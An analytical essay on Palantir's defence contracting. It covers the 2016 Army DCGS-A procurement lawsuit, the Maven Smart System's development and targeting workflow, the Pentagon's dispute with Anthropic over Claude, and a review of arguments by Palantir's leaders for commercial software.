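# Palantir and the Pentagon's preference for commercial software, from the 2016 Army lawsuit to the Maven Smart System

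## The 2016 lawsuit over the Army's intelligence software

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that mainly sells platforms for combining and analysing data. Gotham, the one at issue here, pulls records in different formats from many separate databases and lets a user search, map and link them in one place. Palantir developed it between 2004 and 2009 with an investment from the CIA's venture capital arm. The company licenses Gotham as a finished product to armed forces, police and private companies, but owns the code and ships the updates itself.

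The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) traditionally acquired such systems by writing a specification, hiring a contractor to develop software to match, and reimbursing the contractor's costs plus a fee. The government bears the risk of overruns under such a "cost-plus" contract, but it can shape the system in detail and obtain the code it has paid for.

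The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 (FASA) requires agencies to prefer commercial items "to the maximum extent practicable". A commercial item is a product or service that a company offers for sale, lease or license to the public, including one that needs only modest changes for government use. The current legal term is "commercial products and commercial services". The reason for the preference, according to a Senate report cited in the Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), was that buying proven products could spare the government research, delay and expensive testing.

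Several contracting terms recur below. A program of record is an acquisition program that the Pentagon has formally approved and included in its multi-year budget. A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract, but the agency doesn't have to spend that much. A sole-source contract is one that an agency awards without competition, normally with a written justification that only one supplier can meet the need. A bid protest is a company's formal challenge to the terms or award of a federal contract. Either the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or the Court of Federal Claims can hear it.

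### What the law asks of a buyer

At the time of the lawsuit the military version of the commercial preference stood in section 2377 of title 10 of the US Code. The duties run in order:

1. The agency defines its needs by function, performance or essential physical characteristics, so that commercial items can meet them and their sellers can compete.
2. It does market research "appropriate to the circumstances" before it writes new specifications, and again before it asks for bids above a set value.
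3. It uses the research to determine whether a commercial item meets the need as it is, could meet it with modification, or could meet it if the agency changed the requirement to a reasonable extent.

If no suitable commercial item exists, the agency asks the same question about other products that need no new development. The first duty is qualified by "to the maximum extent practicable", the second has its own qualifier, and the third has neither. An agency has wide freedom in what it concludes, but it must reach a conclusion. The section is now numbered 3453, and PolicyRisk's *Preference for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* reproduces the current text.

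### What the Army's own studies had said

The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), a program of record, was the Army's main system for processing and sharing intelligence. Its first version, Increment 1, ran worldwide. In 2015 the Army's acquisition chief described its data architecture as over ten years old and close to obsolete. Palantir alleged in its complaint that about $6 billion had been spent on the software over fifteen years, a figure the trial judge repeated as an allegation. In 2014 the Army cut Increment 1 short and started planning Increment 2, which was to be built around a new data layer on which everything else would depend.

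In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Marian Blank Horn (2016) reconstructed that planning from the Army's files. In July 2014 MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, compared three options in a market study for the Army: cloud infrastructure, a ready-made commercial data platform, or both together. It favoured the combination and suggested that the Army buy the two commercial pieces first, then integrate the rest onto them. An Army information paper of 7 January 2015 listed "a commercial stand-alone solution (Palantir, IBM)" as one option for the core, alongside a package assembled from separate tools.

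In a July 2015 Trade Space Analysis, the Army's systems analysts scored commercial software, government-owned software and a hybrid of the two on cost, usability and risk. The hybrid scored highest. It would consist of commercial packages with added tools that a third party would write to government specifications, and the analysts expected it to need only minor development. They also found that the best purely commercial products offered much the same ready-made functions.

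None of this was a recommendation to buy Gotham. MITRE did not assess individual vendors, and an Army witness later told GAO that neither study covered the full scope of Increment 2. But the studies did point towards a commercial foundation, while the Army approached industry about development work. It sent out three requests for information between August 2014 and May 2015. In all three, it asked firms about their experience of managing software development projects, but not what finished products they had for sale. In the first, it already named two types of cost-plus contract as the ones it was considering.

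Palantir answered all three requests by urging the Army to buy the core and limit custom work to needs unique to the Army. It cited its work for the Marine Corps, where it used eight contractors to run 25 deployments with more than 15,000 accounts at peak. The Army's Market Research Report of July 2015 devoted two sentences of its more than fifty pages to commercial products. In them, the Army stated that significant portions of the work, such as data fusion, intelligence support to cyber operations and an upgrade to the shared integration backbone, were not for sale as commercial products, so it could not buy the development effort commercially. Of the 43 firms that had answered the second request, the report labelled only Palantir "non-responsive", on the ground that it had given no examples of relevant experience for developing Increment 2.

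The Army issued the solicitation on 23 December 2015, seeking a single contractor to design, develop and integrate Increment 2 over six years, with the government reimbursing costs. Crowell & Moring's *Litigation Forecast 2019* puts the value of the system at $206 million. Any firm could compete for the contract, so it was not sole-source. But Palantir sold at fixed prices and lacked the kind of accounting systems the solicitation required, so a bid based on its product would have broken the terms.

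### Why GAO and the court disagreed

Palantir protested to GAO on 16 February 2016, the day bids were due. It argued for buying in phases, with a commercial platform first and integration work under separate contracts, which was close to what MITRE had suggested. It did not claim in the protest that it could supply everything.

The Army had a serious answer. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016) records testimony from the head of contracting at Aberdeen Proving Ground that a government which buys the platform itself and hands it to an integrator implicitly vouches that the parts will work together, and is responsible if they don't. A single contractor would carry that risk. It would also have to give the government the integration code, developed at public expense, so that the Army could support the system later. Losing these protections is a real drawback of buying a finished core, and the second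 has become more important as the Pentagon has come to rely on software it does not own.

GAO does not overturn an agency's judgment about commercial items unless the protester shows it to be unreasonable. On 18 May 2016, GAO denied the protest, finding that the Army's research was adequate and its wish for one integrator was reasonable.

A company that loses at GAO can bring its case again in the Court of Federal Claims, which need not follow GAO's decisions and can issue injunctions, whereas GAO can only make recommendations. Palantir sued on 30 June. The next day, six months after the solicitation had gone out, two Army contracting officials signed a "Determination of Non-Commercial Item" declaring that no commercial item or combination of items could meet the requirement. Horn called the timing unusual and wrote that, even if she counted the document as timely, it mirrored the earlier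 market report and added no evidence. On 3 November 2016 she ruled for Palantir and permanently barred the Army from awarding a contract under the solicitation.

The court, too, defers to agencies, and it worked from much the same record as GAO, to which the judge added expert reports and some depositions. The two differed mostly because they asked different questions. GAO asked whether the Army's chosen approach was reasonable, while Judge Horn asked whether the Army had taken the step that comes before choosing. She found no document from before the solicitation showing which commercial products the Army had considered, or why modifying one would not do. The statute did not then require a written record, but she could not find the decision rational without some trace of one. Given their different questions, GAO took the MITRE study and the 2015 information paper as proof that the Army had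 done its research, while Horn took them as evidence that the Army knew of a commercial option and failed to follow it up.

GAO and Horn also differed on how much of a system the commercial preference covers. GAO considered a few missing capabilities enough to justify treating all of Increment 2 as development work. Horn read the law as requiring the Army to find out whether a commercial item could meet its needs "in part or in full". Her reading seems to fit better with the statute, which expressly allows for modified products and modified requirements. It is also harder for an agency with a large integrated system to satisfy, because nearly any such system contains some part that is sold commercially.

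Government lawyers had a precedent that showed the danger of combining commercial products. After its creation in 2003, the Department of Homeland Security tried to integrate off-the-shelf financial software, spent $52 million with no discernible results, and gave up. The Federal Circuit later upheld the department's decision to require a system that was already integrated. Horn accepted the precedent but distinguished it from the Army's case, because Homeland Security had tried more than one way of buying, while the Army had pursued only development. The episode is still evidence that buying commercial parts can be risky, since the department failed to integrate them.

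A protester must also show that the agency's error harmed it. Before a contract is awarded, the protester need only show a "non-trivial competitive injury" that a court can remedy. Palantir's expert, one of its own engineers, reported that Gotham met 581 of the Army's 898 performance requirements as it came and another 242 after routine configuration, while the remaining 75 needed new add-ons. The Army's expert said there was too little information to show that Gotham met all the requirements, but he did not establish that it could not. The judge found this sufficient to show injury and declined to go further. The figures are the Palantir expert's own, and no court found that Gotham worked for the Army.

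The order was narrow. Horn wrote that she was not instructing the Army to accept Palantir's platform or telling it how to carry out its inquiry. Before awarding a contract, the Army had to properly determine whether a commercial product would meet its needs, and it could still conclude, with reasons, that none would. The program's manager declared that the Army "desperately needed" the new data architecture, but Horn thought the delay was manageable because Increment 1 was working and the Army expected development to take years.

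The government appealed. It argued that the trial court had added duties to the statute by faulting the Army for failing to "fully investigate", "fully explore", "examine" and "evaluate" commercial options, when the text uses only the word "determine". On 7 September 2018 the Federal Circuit unanimously affirmed the injunction. It held that the judge's verbs, read in context, were synonyms for "determine" and had not changed the legal standard.

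Lawyers who advise contractors still saw a large change. Arnold & Porter's *Palantir* (2018) suggested that the case might become one of the decade's most significant procurement precedents, and Inside Government Contracts (2018) described section 2377 as "largely-overlooked" until then. By Horn's account, only two earlier protests in her court had cited the section in the 22 years since FASA, and neither had directly tested it.

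### The claim of bad faith

Palantir had also alleged that Army intelligence officials were biased against it and had steered the purchase elsewhere. The evidence included a report by the Army's test command, dated 25 April 2012 and based on surveys of 100 operators and supervisors, which contained a comment that Palantir was "far superior to the DCGS suite". The command withdrew the report, ordered copies destroyed, and issued a revised version a month later without the comment.

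An Army general investigated in 2012. He concluded that the test command had made the decision itself, because the recommendations went beyond what such a report should contain, and that nobody had applied improper pressure. He also found that some intelligence staff had at times "lost some of their objectivity" about Palantir. Horn allowed depositions of two senior officials and doubted the credibility of one. But Palantir lacked the clear and convincing evidence needed to overcome the legal presumption that officials act in good faith, so she rejected the claim, though she remarked on the "unfortunate conduct" of some Army personnel. Palantir won because the Army had not properly researched whether commercial products could meet its needs. The ruling did not establish that officials had suppressed a better product, which matters when reading accounts of these years by Palantir's leaders,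 such as Alex Karp's in *The Technological Republic*.

### How Palantir got the work

Before the appeal was decided, the Army gave up the single six-year development contract and split the modernisation into smaller purchases, which it called capability drops. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon, an established defence contractor, to compete for Capability Drop 1, software for intelligence analysts in the field. The contracts were worth up to $876 million over ten years. After soldiers tried both companies' products, the Army picked Palantir in March 2019.

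This was a better test of Gotham than anything in the litigation, because users compared working software rather than descriptions of corporate experience, as the earlier process had. But nobody knows what the 2015 plan would have produced, and the Army took more than two years after the injunction to reach a purchase. The lawsuit led to a competition that included finished products. Palantir has since benefited from awards made without competition, which rest on a different argument.

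Congress meanwhile tightened the law. In December 2017 it required every service's version of the Distributed Common Ground System to follow section 2377, and told the responsible acquisition executives to certify that future purchases would comply. A 2019 amendment required agencies to document their market research, which closed the gap that had troubled the trial judge. Since December 2025, according to the text in PolicyRisk, a program manager who wants to buy something non-commercial must first submit a memorandum, signed by a senior acquisition executive, confirming that no suitable commercial or already developed product exists. An executive order President Trump issued in April 2025 had similarly directed agencies to buy commercial products and services to the maximum extent practicable and to put proposals for custom ones through a further review.

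### The protests against the Defense Intelligence Agency

Palantir has since used the commercial preference against the Defense Intelligence Agency. It protested over a project called Prometheus in 2025, over MARS, the agency's new database on foreign militaries, in May 2026, and over ASTRA in July 2026. The agency withdrew the ASTRA solicitation after four days. GAO lists the MARS and ASTRA protests as separate cases. All three disputes ended in dismissal or withdrawal, not a ruling for Palantir, so they are weak evidence that the agency broke the law. But the ASTRA withdrawal suggests that a protest can stop a purchase, at least for a time, without a ruling.

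The agency replied that MARS already consists mostly of commercial software. The Army could have said something similar in 2016, when DCGS-A already included about a hundred commercial products. But a contractor can still custom-build the layer that joins a system's commercial parts, and Palantir sells software for that layer.

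## The Maven Smart System: how a commercial platform became a permanent Pentagon program

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the best-known use of Palantir's software as a joining layer. It puts military data on one map and supports targeting and command. MSS grew out of Project Maven, a wider effort that the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to have AI sort through drone footage, because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran the project day to day under General Jack Shanahan.

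### From Google to Palantir

Cukor's first choice of supplier was Google's research labs, not Palantir. The journalist Katrina Manson, who spoke to him every Friday for a year for her book *Project Maven*, described his search in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). He made no progress with the labs and ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google was to provide both the vision algorithms and the display, a sort of Google Earth for war.

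In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to cancel the work. Trope thinks, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, that Google probably had no contractual right to cancel. The company continued the work but did not seek a follow-on contract, and it kept selling the Pentagon other services, such as cloud security.

Cukor then called Palantir, whose software he had known since about 2009. The company insisted on doing the data analysis as well as the display. Over six months it developed a pilot in competition with other firms, some of which dropped out. Manson thinks Cukor always expected Palantir to win. Some people accused him of favouring the company, which he strongly disputes, and as far as Manson knows no investigation upheld the charge. The competition seems weaker than the soldiers' trials that later decided Capability Drop 1.

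In a published book extract, Manson (2026, *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*) writes that Palantir was on its way out of the Pentagon when it won its first Maven contract. That looks a little overstated, since the Army had shortlisted the company for Capability Drop 1 in March 2018. But Maven gave Palantir a foothold well beyond the Army.

### How a targeting task runs

Maven covers several lines of AI work, including the computer-vision models that detect objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform that displays those detections alongside other data, though people often use the two names interchangeably. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, produced the vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences.

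The think tank CSIS has pieced together how MSS works from public demonstrations, Manson's reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a targeting task goes roughly like this:

1. Data feeds arrive from drones, radar, intercepted signals and other sources, and MSS shows them on one map. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
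2. A vision model scans the imagery and draws a yellow box around a possible target.
3. A person checks the model's label. A few clicks then move the detection into a targeting workflow.
4. MSS proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could make the strike. The user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. An officer chooses one and orders the strike.
6. Staff review the result through the surveillance feeds.

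Before MSS, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. It is less clear how often units run the whole targeting sequence inside MSS. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) said targeting directly from the platform might come later. By that account, MSS was mainly producing targets for people to review elsewhere.

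Palantir supplies the platform, which consists of data-integration software, the map, the workflows, and a layer that connects language models to them. Manson counts more than fifty companies that contribute to MSS, and Amazon and Microsoft supply algorithms for Maven. The government provides the sensors, the data, NGA's vision models, and the people who check the output and make the decisions.

Palantir kept the rights to its core platform and gave the government rights to the Maven-specific logic configured on top, according to *AI is a tool for the American worker, not his replacement*, an extract from a book by Palantir executives Sankar and Hart. Official descriptions differ. A Marine Corps message quoted by Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, describes MSS as a "government-owned, contractor-operated, commercial software platform", while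 Stanley has called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product. If Sankar and Hart are right, "government-owned" can't apply to the core platform.

MSS is therefore a commercial core with a good deal of military work around it. Even Palantir did not at first present the whole system as a finished product. When it won the main contract in 2024, its head of defence growth told reporters that the company was taking a prototype into production (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

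The arrangement resembles the one MITRE suggested to the Army in 2014, which also had Palantir as the main integrator. The Pentagon gets a single company responsible for the system, as the Army wanted in 2016, but it does not get the code.

### Cukor's fight over payment and ownership

When Maven began, the Pentagon bought software much as it bought hardware, paying an integrator a large sum for development and then small amounts for patches. Cukor told Congress that this didn't suit software, because good suppliers develop, test and release it continuously. He said Maven should cost about the same each year. He bought through Broad Agency Announcements, flexible contracts that the Pentagon classes as research, because they let him change the product while units were using it.

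Using research contracts created a problem because the Pentagon generally expects to own the intellectual property from research it funds. Cukor refused to apply that expectation to the platforms. Sankar and Hart quote his rule as "platform IP belongs to the vendor", with the configurations on top belonging to the customer. He reasoned that the companies had already spent years and billions of dollars on their products and would have no reason to take part if they had to hand them over.

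His opponents also had a case. Trope explains that the Pentagon wants rights in AI systems so it can repair and upgrade them with or without the original contractor. He cites a 2006 report in which the GAO found that the Army and Air Force had too few rights to technical data on equipment such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, which limited their freedom to change maintenance plans to save money. In August 2025, after Cukor had left, the Pentagon issued guidance on securing such rights in AI programs.

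Cukor's argument works better for Palantir's data platform than for the vision models. The first Maven algorithms, which the team sent to US forces in Somalia, processed each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off and analysts soon stopped using them. Making the algorithms useful took work alongside those analysts. Cukor's rule lets the government keep the configurations it pays for, though a configuration made for one platform may be of little use on another.

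Sankar and Hart present the investigations of Cukor as punishment for success. Anonymous complaints accused him of corruption and illegal contracting, among other things. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the team had followed procurement rules in managing Maven's contracts but had not formally documented how it monitored them. The two executives have an obvious interest in the story, but the passages they quote from the report support their account of the contracts.

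Cukor's view has prevailed, at least on payment. In September 2026 Stanley said he would rather pay for a licence than own software, and called the Pentagon "a commercial-first organization", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

### From prototype to program of record

The $480 million contract of May 2024 was for five years and covered the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations of a particular type or in a particular region. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing growing demand.

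Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. These counts are loose, and the number of people with access shows little about how much they use the system.

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System (MSS) a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own budget line. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the memo also moved management of MSS from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office, and moved its contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. Feinberg allowed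 officials to adjust the timetable if a step would disrupt service to troops.

Making MSS a program of record fit awkwardly with Maven's history. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee, Stanley complained that programs of record had too often delivered technology that was obsolete on arrival, and said traditional ones were not built for speed. The same statement lists making MSS a program of record among his office's plans. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that MSS could not have grown as it did if it had become a program of record earlier. She thought the new status would push the armed services to organise training and maintenance, but might also stifle the innovation that had made MSS popular.

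The fiscal 2027 funding request is far larger than the original contract. Budget documents show a request for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. CSIS puts the request for MSS and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, at $2.3 billion. Either one-year sum exceeds Palantir's total contract ceiling through 2029, though the request may include costs besides Palantir's licences and Congress does not have to grant it.

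It is not publicly known whether the designation took effect on time. Shortly before the deadline, a Pentagon official said only that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options". On 20 October, Vincent reported that the Marine Corps had opened MSS accounts to authorised personnel at every level from 1 October, but did not say that MSS had become a program of record. By late November, the Coast Guard was also planning to adopt the platform, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

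### What the performance figures show

The claim that MSS saves staff rests mainly on exercises. In 2023 and 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran a targeting cell of about 20 people with MSS. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, they could match the cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Even if the comparison is rough, that is a large reduction in staff. But an exercise is easier than an invasion, and some of the reduction may come from other technology introduced in the two decades between them.

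In the war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by Stanley's count, 13,000 in 38 days. An NGA official told Manson that the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, and that computer vision had raised this to 1,000 and language models to 5,000.

The wartime total averages about 340 targets a day, far below 5,000, so something other than the speed of finding targets probably limited the daily number after the first day. Stanley himself has said the war showed the need to plan operations around stocks of munitions. Manson cautions that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI.

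It is harder to say how much of the gain is due to Palantir. The NGA official credited vision and language models, and Palantir mostly brings in other suppliers' models. Stanley in effect replies that even the best vision model is useless to analysts who must switch between eight disconnected screens. That seems right, and it is the best argument for the platform. But the published figures do not separate the platform's contribution from the models', and none comes from a trial against a rival product or a government-built system.

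They also leave out accuracy. Stanley told Congress that MSS and a companion data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", without defining when the measurement starts or stops. CSIS writes that MSS can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates. There is no public count of how many detections were wrong or how many errors the human check caught. Most of the wartime evidence comes from officials responsible for the system, so it makes a decent case that MSS is fast but a much weaker case that it works well.

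Speeding up one command is also a narrower achievement than Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services. Feinberg's memo puts AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of that effort. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide it and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. The services were duplicating work, restrictive rules limited access to data, and lessons from experiments were not widely shared. A shared platform might reduce the duplication, but the Pentagon would have to fix the other problems itself, whatever software it buys. More than a year later, people who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop said the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence that it was moving beyond fragmented deployments.

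### The language model that proved hard to replace

MSS also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Staff can query the data in plain English, analyse documents they upload, or ask for possible courses of action. Palantir's commercial customers choose a model from a catalogue, but classified networks offered far less choice. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to make its models available on those networks, and its model Claude powered MSS's language functions.

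In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a separate portal for AI tools. The Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon argued that no vendor should have a veto over lawful military use and, later, that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of the company's models. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet do either task safely and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. It agreed that other military decisions were the Pentagon's to make.

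On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Yet when Manson spoke to Hendrix that spring, she reported that MSS was using Claude in the war with Iran.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said the Pentagon couldn't simply switch models because it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and fitting another model into classified systems took a lot of work. He promised that it would not happen again. Palantir says its software works with any model, which may well be true, but that is of little use until someone has integrated another model into the classified network. The Pentagon had not arranged for this before its dispute with its only model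 supplier.

The courts have since split. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation made under a different statute on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

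Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to provide their models on classified networks. CSIS could not establish which of these models, if any, would be available in MSS, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have said publicly which models MSS runs now. In March, Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said only that the company's products would "probably be integrated with other LLMs".

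## The case Palantir's leaders make for commercial software

Palantir's leaders have also argued for their kind of software in public, most prominently in *The Technological Republic* (2025), a bestselling book by Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. Karp and Zamiska argue that software companies have a duty to help defend the country.

Palantir made a different claim in court in 2016, that the government should look for finished products before paying for custom ones. A person could accept either claim without the other, since an engineer could fulfil the duty by writing custom software as a government employee, and a taxpayer could want the Army to buy ready-made software without thinking that engineers owe the Army anything. Karp and Zamiska mostly defend the duty. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, defends the buying rule in *The Defense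 Reformation*, an October 2024 essay that he later attached to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025).

### The argument of the book

Karp and Zamiska begin in the 1940s, when the federal government started to support research that led to rockets, satellites and the precursors of AI, and Silicon Valley became a centre of military production. Fairchild, an early semiconductor company, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, all the Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. Karp and Zamiska think the Valley has forgotten this because it prefers to credit its success to its own inventiveness.

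Its engineers then turned to advertising, shopping and social media. *America's Discontent with Democracy* (Review of Democracy, 2025) summarizes the complaint that the engineers best able to help the military are also the most reluctant to work with it. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven would fit that description. According to a chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, *The Technological Republic, by Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska*, Karp and Zamiska attribute this reluctance partly to universities that took apart the Western canon without replacing it, and partly to a generation that has never known a great-power war. They also blame the government for giving up the kind of large research effort that produced the atomic bomb and the internet.

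Karp and Zamiska also expect software to be the basis of deterrence in this century, as nuclear weapons were in the last. They point to Chinese work on facial recognition and drone swarms as a sign that rivals will build such tools whatever American engineers decide. They therefore oppose a halt to AI development, though they want safeguards against AI acting unchecked in defence networks and power grids. They conclude that Silicon Valley's engineering elite has "an affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defence.

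### How software companies work, and what happened in Afghanistan

The third part of the book is about organisation, with Palantir as the model. In a passage that Arnold Kling quotes in his review for Econlib, Karp and Zamiska accept that every institution has to raise some people above others. They care more about how fast it can rearrange those ranks, and how much energy its staff put into maintaining them and promoting themselves. When something fails, employees are supposed to look for causes in the system instead of shifting the blame. Their examples include a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site and manuals on improvised comedy.

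They see government as slow and bureaucratic by comparison, and think it should experiment more and trust the people closest to a problem. The Army's 2015 solicitation would have hindered a company run this way. A supplier that found a better approach halfway through the six-year, cost-plus project would have had limited freedom to adopt it and little to gain from finishing early.

Karp and Zamiska describe how troops in Afghanistan used Palantir's software in 2012 to anticipate where roadside bombs might be. They write that it had "a committed band of supporters", particularly in the special forces, whose teams had to search across databases quickly before a mission. This account comes from the same period as the disputed test-command report. It is decent evidence that some soldiers wanted the product, but it doesn't show that Gotham could have replaced DCGS-A. Kling wished Karp and Zamiska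 had given examples of how Palantir got through the long evaluations and internal politics of large customers. The court record is much more informative on that point.

### What the history supports

Karp and Zamiska start their argument from the public money that built their industry. The Stanford Review, in a sympathetic account, treats the Pentagon's early funding of Silicon Valley as part of the book's main premise.

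But a duty to do defence work doesn't follow from that funding alone. An industry could also repay the public through taxes or medical research. Karp and Zamiska quote a 1944 letter that partly supports this, in which President Roosevelt wanted to apply the lessons of wartime science in peacetime, with public health among his aims. The case for defence work therefore depends on their forecast about AI and rival powers. The use of MSS in the war with Iran gives that forecast some support, but it has little to do with what engineers owe the public.

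If anything, the same history is evidence against a preference for buying commercial products. In the 1940s and 1950s, the government chose goals and paid scientists and companies to develop ballistic missiles, rather than buying finished ones. Karp and Zamiska even criticise today's reliance on private companies as a "near-total placement of faith in the market". That criticism could support a larger government software service as easily as a larger contract for Palantir.

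Sankar writes that "the 1960s are gone" because private companies now spend far more on research and development than the government does. If so, a government that insists on developing its own software cuts itself off from most of the country's technical work.

### Sankar's case against the single buyer

Sankar thinks the American defence market is in practice a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He argues that the Pentagon's very detailed requirements and regulations drive away companies that can earn more from other customers. In his view, the specialists that remain follow the Pentagon's rules instead of responding to competitors, and over time they come to resemble the Pentagon. He also sees no rival buyer whose choices could show that a program has chosen badly.

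His remedy is to make parts of the government compete with each other. Several programs would have overlapping jobs, and the combatant commands would get their own money, perhaps 5% of the budget, to choose between them. A program manager who insisted on custom software could then lose to a colleague who had adopted something that already worked. This is probably the best argument in the essay, because it explains why the government, unlike private companies, needs a commercial preference in law.

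It also fits awkwardly with Palantir's recent success. Sankar writes that apparent duplication is "insurance against complacency", but the Pentagon now wants all the services to use one Palantir platform, the Maven Smart System.

Sankar's history is more doubtful. He traces the problem to a 1993 dinner, known as the Last Supper, at which the defence secretary told 51 large contractors, of which five remain, that they would not all survive. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Myths of the Last Supper* disputes that the dinner caused the break with the technology sector. Sankar also writes that specialist contractors' share of defence spending rose from 6% before the Berlin Wall fell to 86% now, but the note under his chart limits the data to major weapon systems and some additional spending, so the figures are weak evidence about software. His account of incentives could still be right even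 if he has the cause and the date wrong.

Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* raises the more serious problem that a single buyer can still be weak if it depends on a few suppliers, lacks technical data or can't credibly move the work elsewhere. Competition for the first contract is then not enough, and the government has to keep alternatives available throughout a system's life. Sankar partly agrees, since he wants several competing companies and interoperability rules from the start. But he worries much less about dependence on one supplier. He calls the fear that companies will switch off their products in wartime "a tired excuse", because contracts can guarantee continuity.

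Sankar concedes that cost-plus contracts may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier but thinks they are wrong for 95% of purchases. A contractor that gets its costs back has little reason to work faster or cut its price. His main example is SpaceX, which he says developed its rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. He adds that commercial innovation has made launches 1,000 times cheaper, though that figure relies on an estimate for Starship, SpaceX's newer rocket.

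The SpaceX example is good evidence about who should bear development costs, but weaker evidence for buying finished products, since the rocket did not exist when SpaceX began. A fixed-price contract for custom software would also give the supplier a reason to hurry. The soldiers' trials that decided Capability Drop 1 are more directly relevant to Palantir's claim.

Sankar also wants companies to risk their own money on research, as they do in commercial markets, instead of charging taxpayers for failed experiments. The drawback is that a company that has paid for its product will want to keep the rights to it. Cukor accepted this when he let Maven's suppliers own their platforms. The Flaw's *The “Mother Of All Venture Capital”* asks why, if the government behaves like a giant venture capital fund, it doesn't invest in itself. Sankar's nearest answer is that soldiers will not build industrial-strength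 platforms, "not without $10 billion and the nation's top computer scientists". He doesn't explain where the figure comes from. He also doesn't make the comparison a buyer would most like to see, between a Palantir product and software from a well-funded government team.

He calls FASA's commercial preference "the most violated law in the land" but gives no count of violations. There were few protests under the law before Palantir's, which could mean that agencies were ignoring it without challenge or that they were mostly obeying it.

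Sankar's argument also weakens Karp and Zamiska's claim that engineers lack patriotism. If good companies left defence because the Pentagon was a bad customer, a lack of patriotism explains less of the gap, and fixing the contracts would do more to close it than urging programmers to serve their country.

### Reviewers and the authors' replies

The book's admirers mostly praise its moral and cultural side. The Kirk Center's reviewer of *The Technological Republic* calls Karp and Zamiska "fantastic storytellers" and finds in the book a case for civic and liberal arts education. Alex Priou finds its spirit "manifestly noble" and reads it as a call for business leaders to accept public responsibilities. Neither point helps an official choose between a licence and a development contract.

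Others doubt that Karp and Zamiska have made their case for a national purpose. Tanner Greer writes in *Book Notes*, at The Scholar's Stage, that he would be embarrassed to have published the book. He is interested in the engineer's debt to the nation and has written his own essay about it, but says the idea resurfaces "at random points" in the book and never becomes its thesis. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, calls the book bracing but "a semi-Jeremiad with an unanswered question". Kling asks whether a partnership between engineers and political leaders is the solution, and what role it would leave for everyone else. He also wanted recommendations for public officials.

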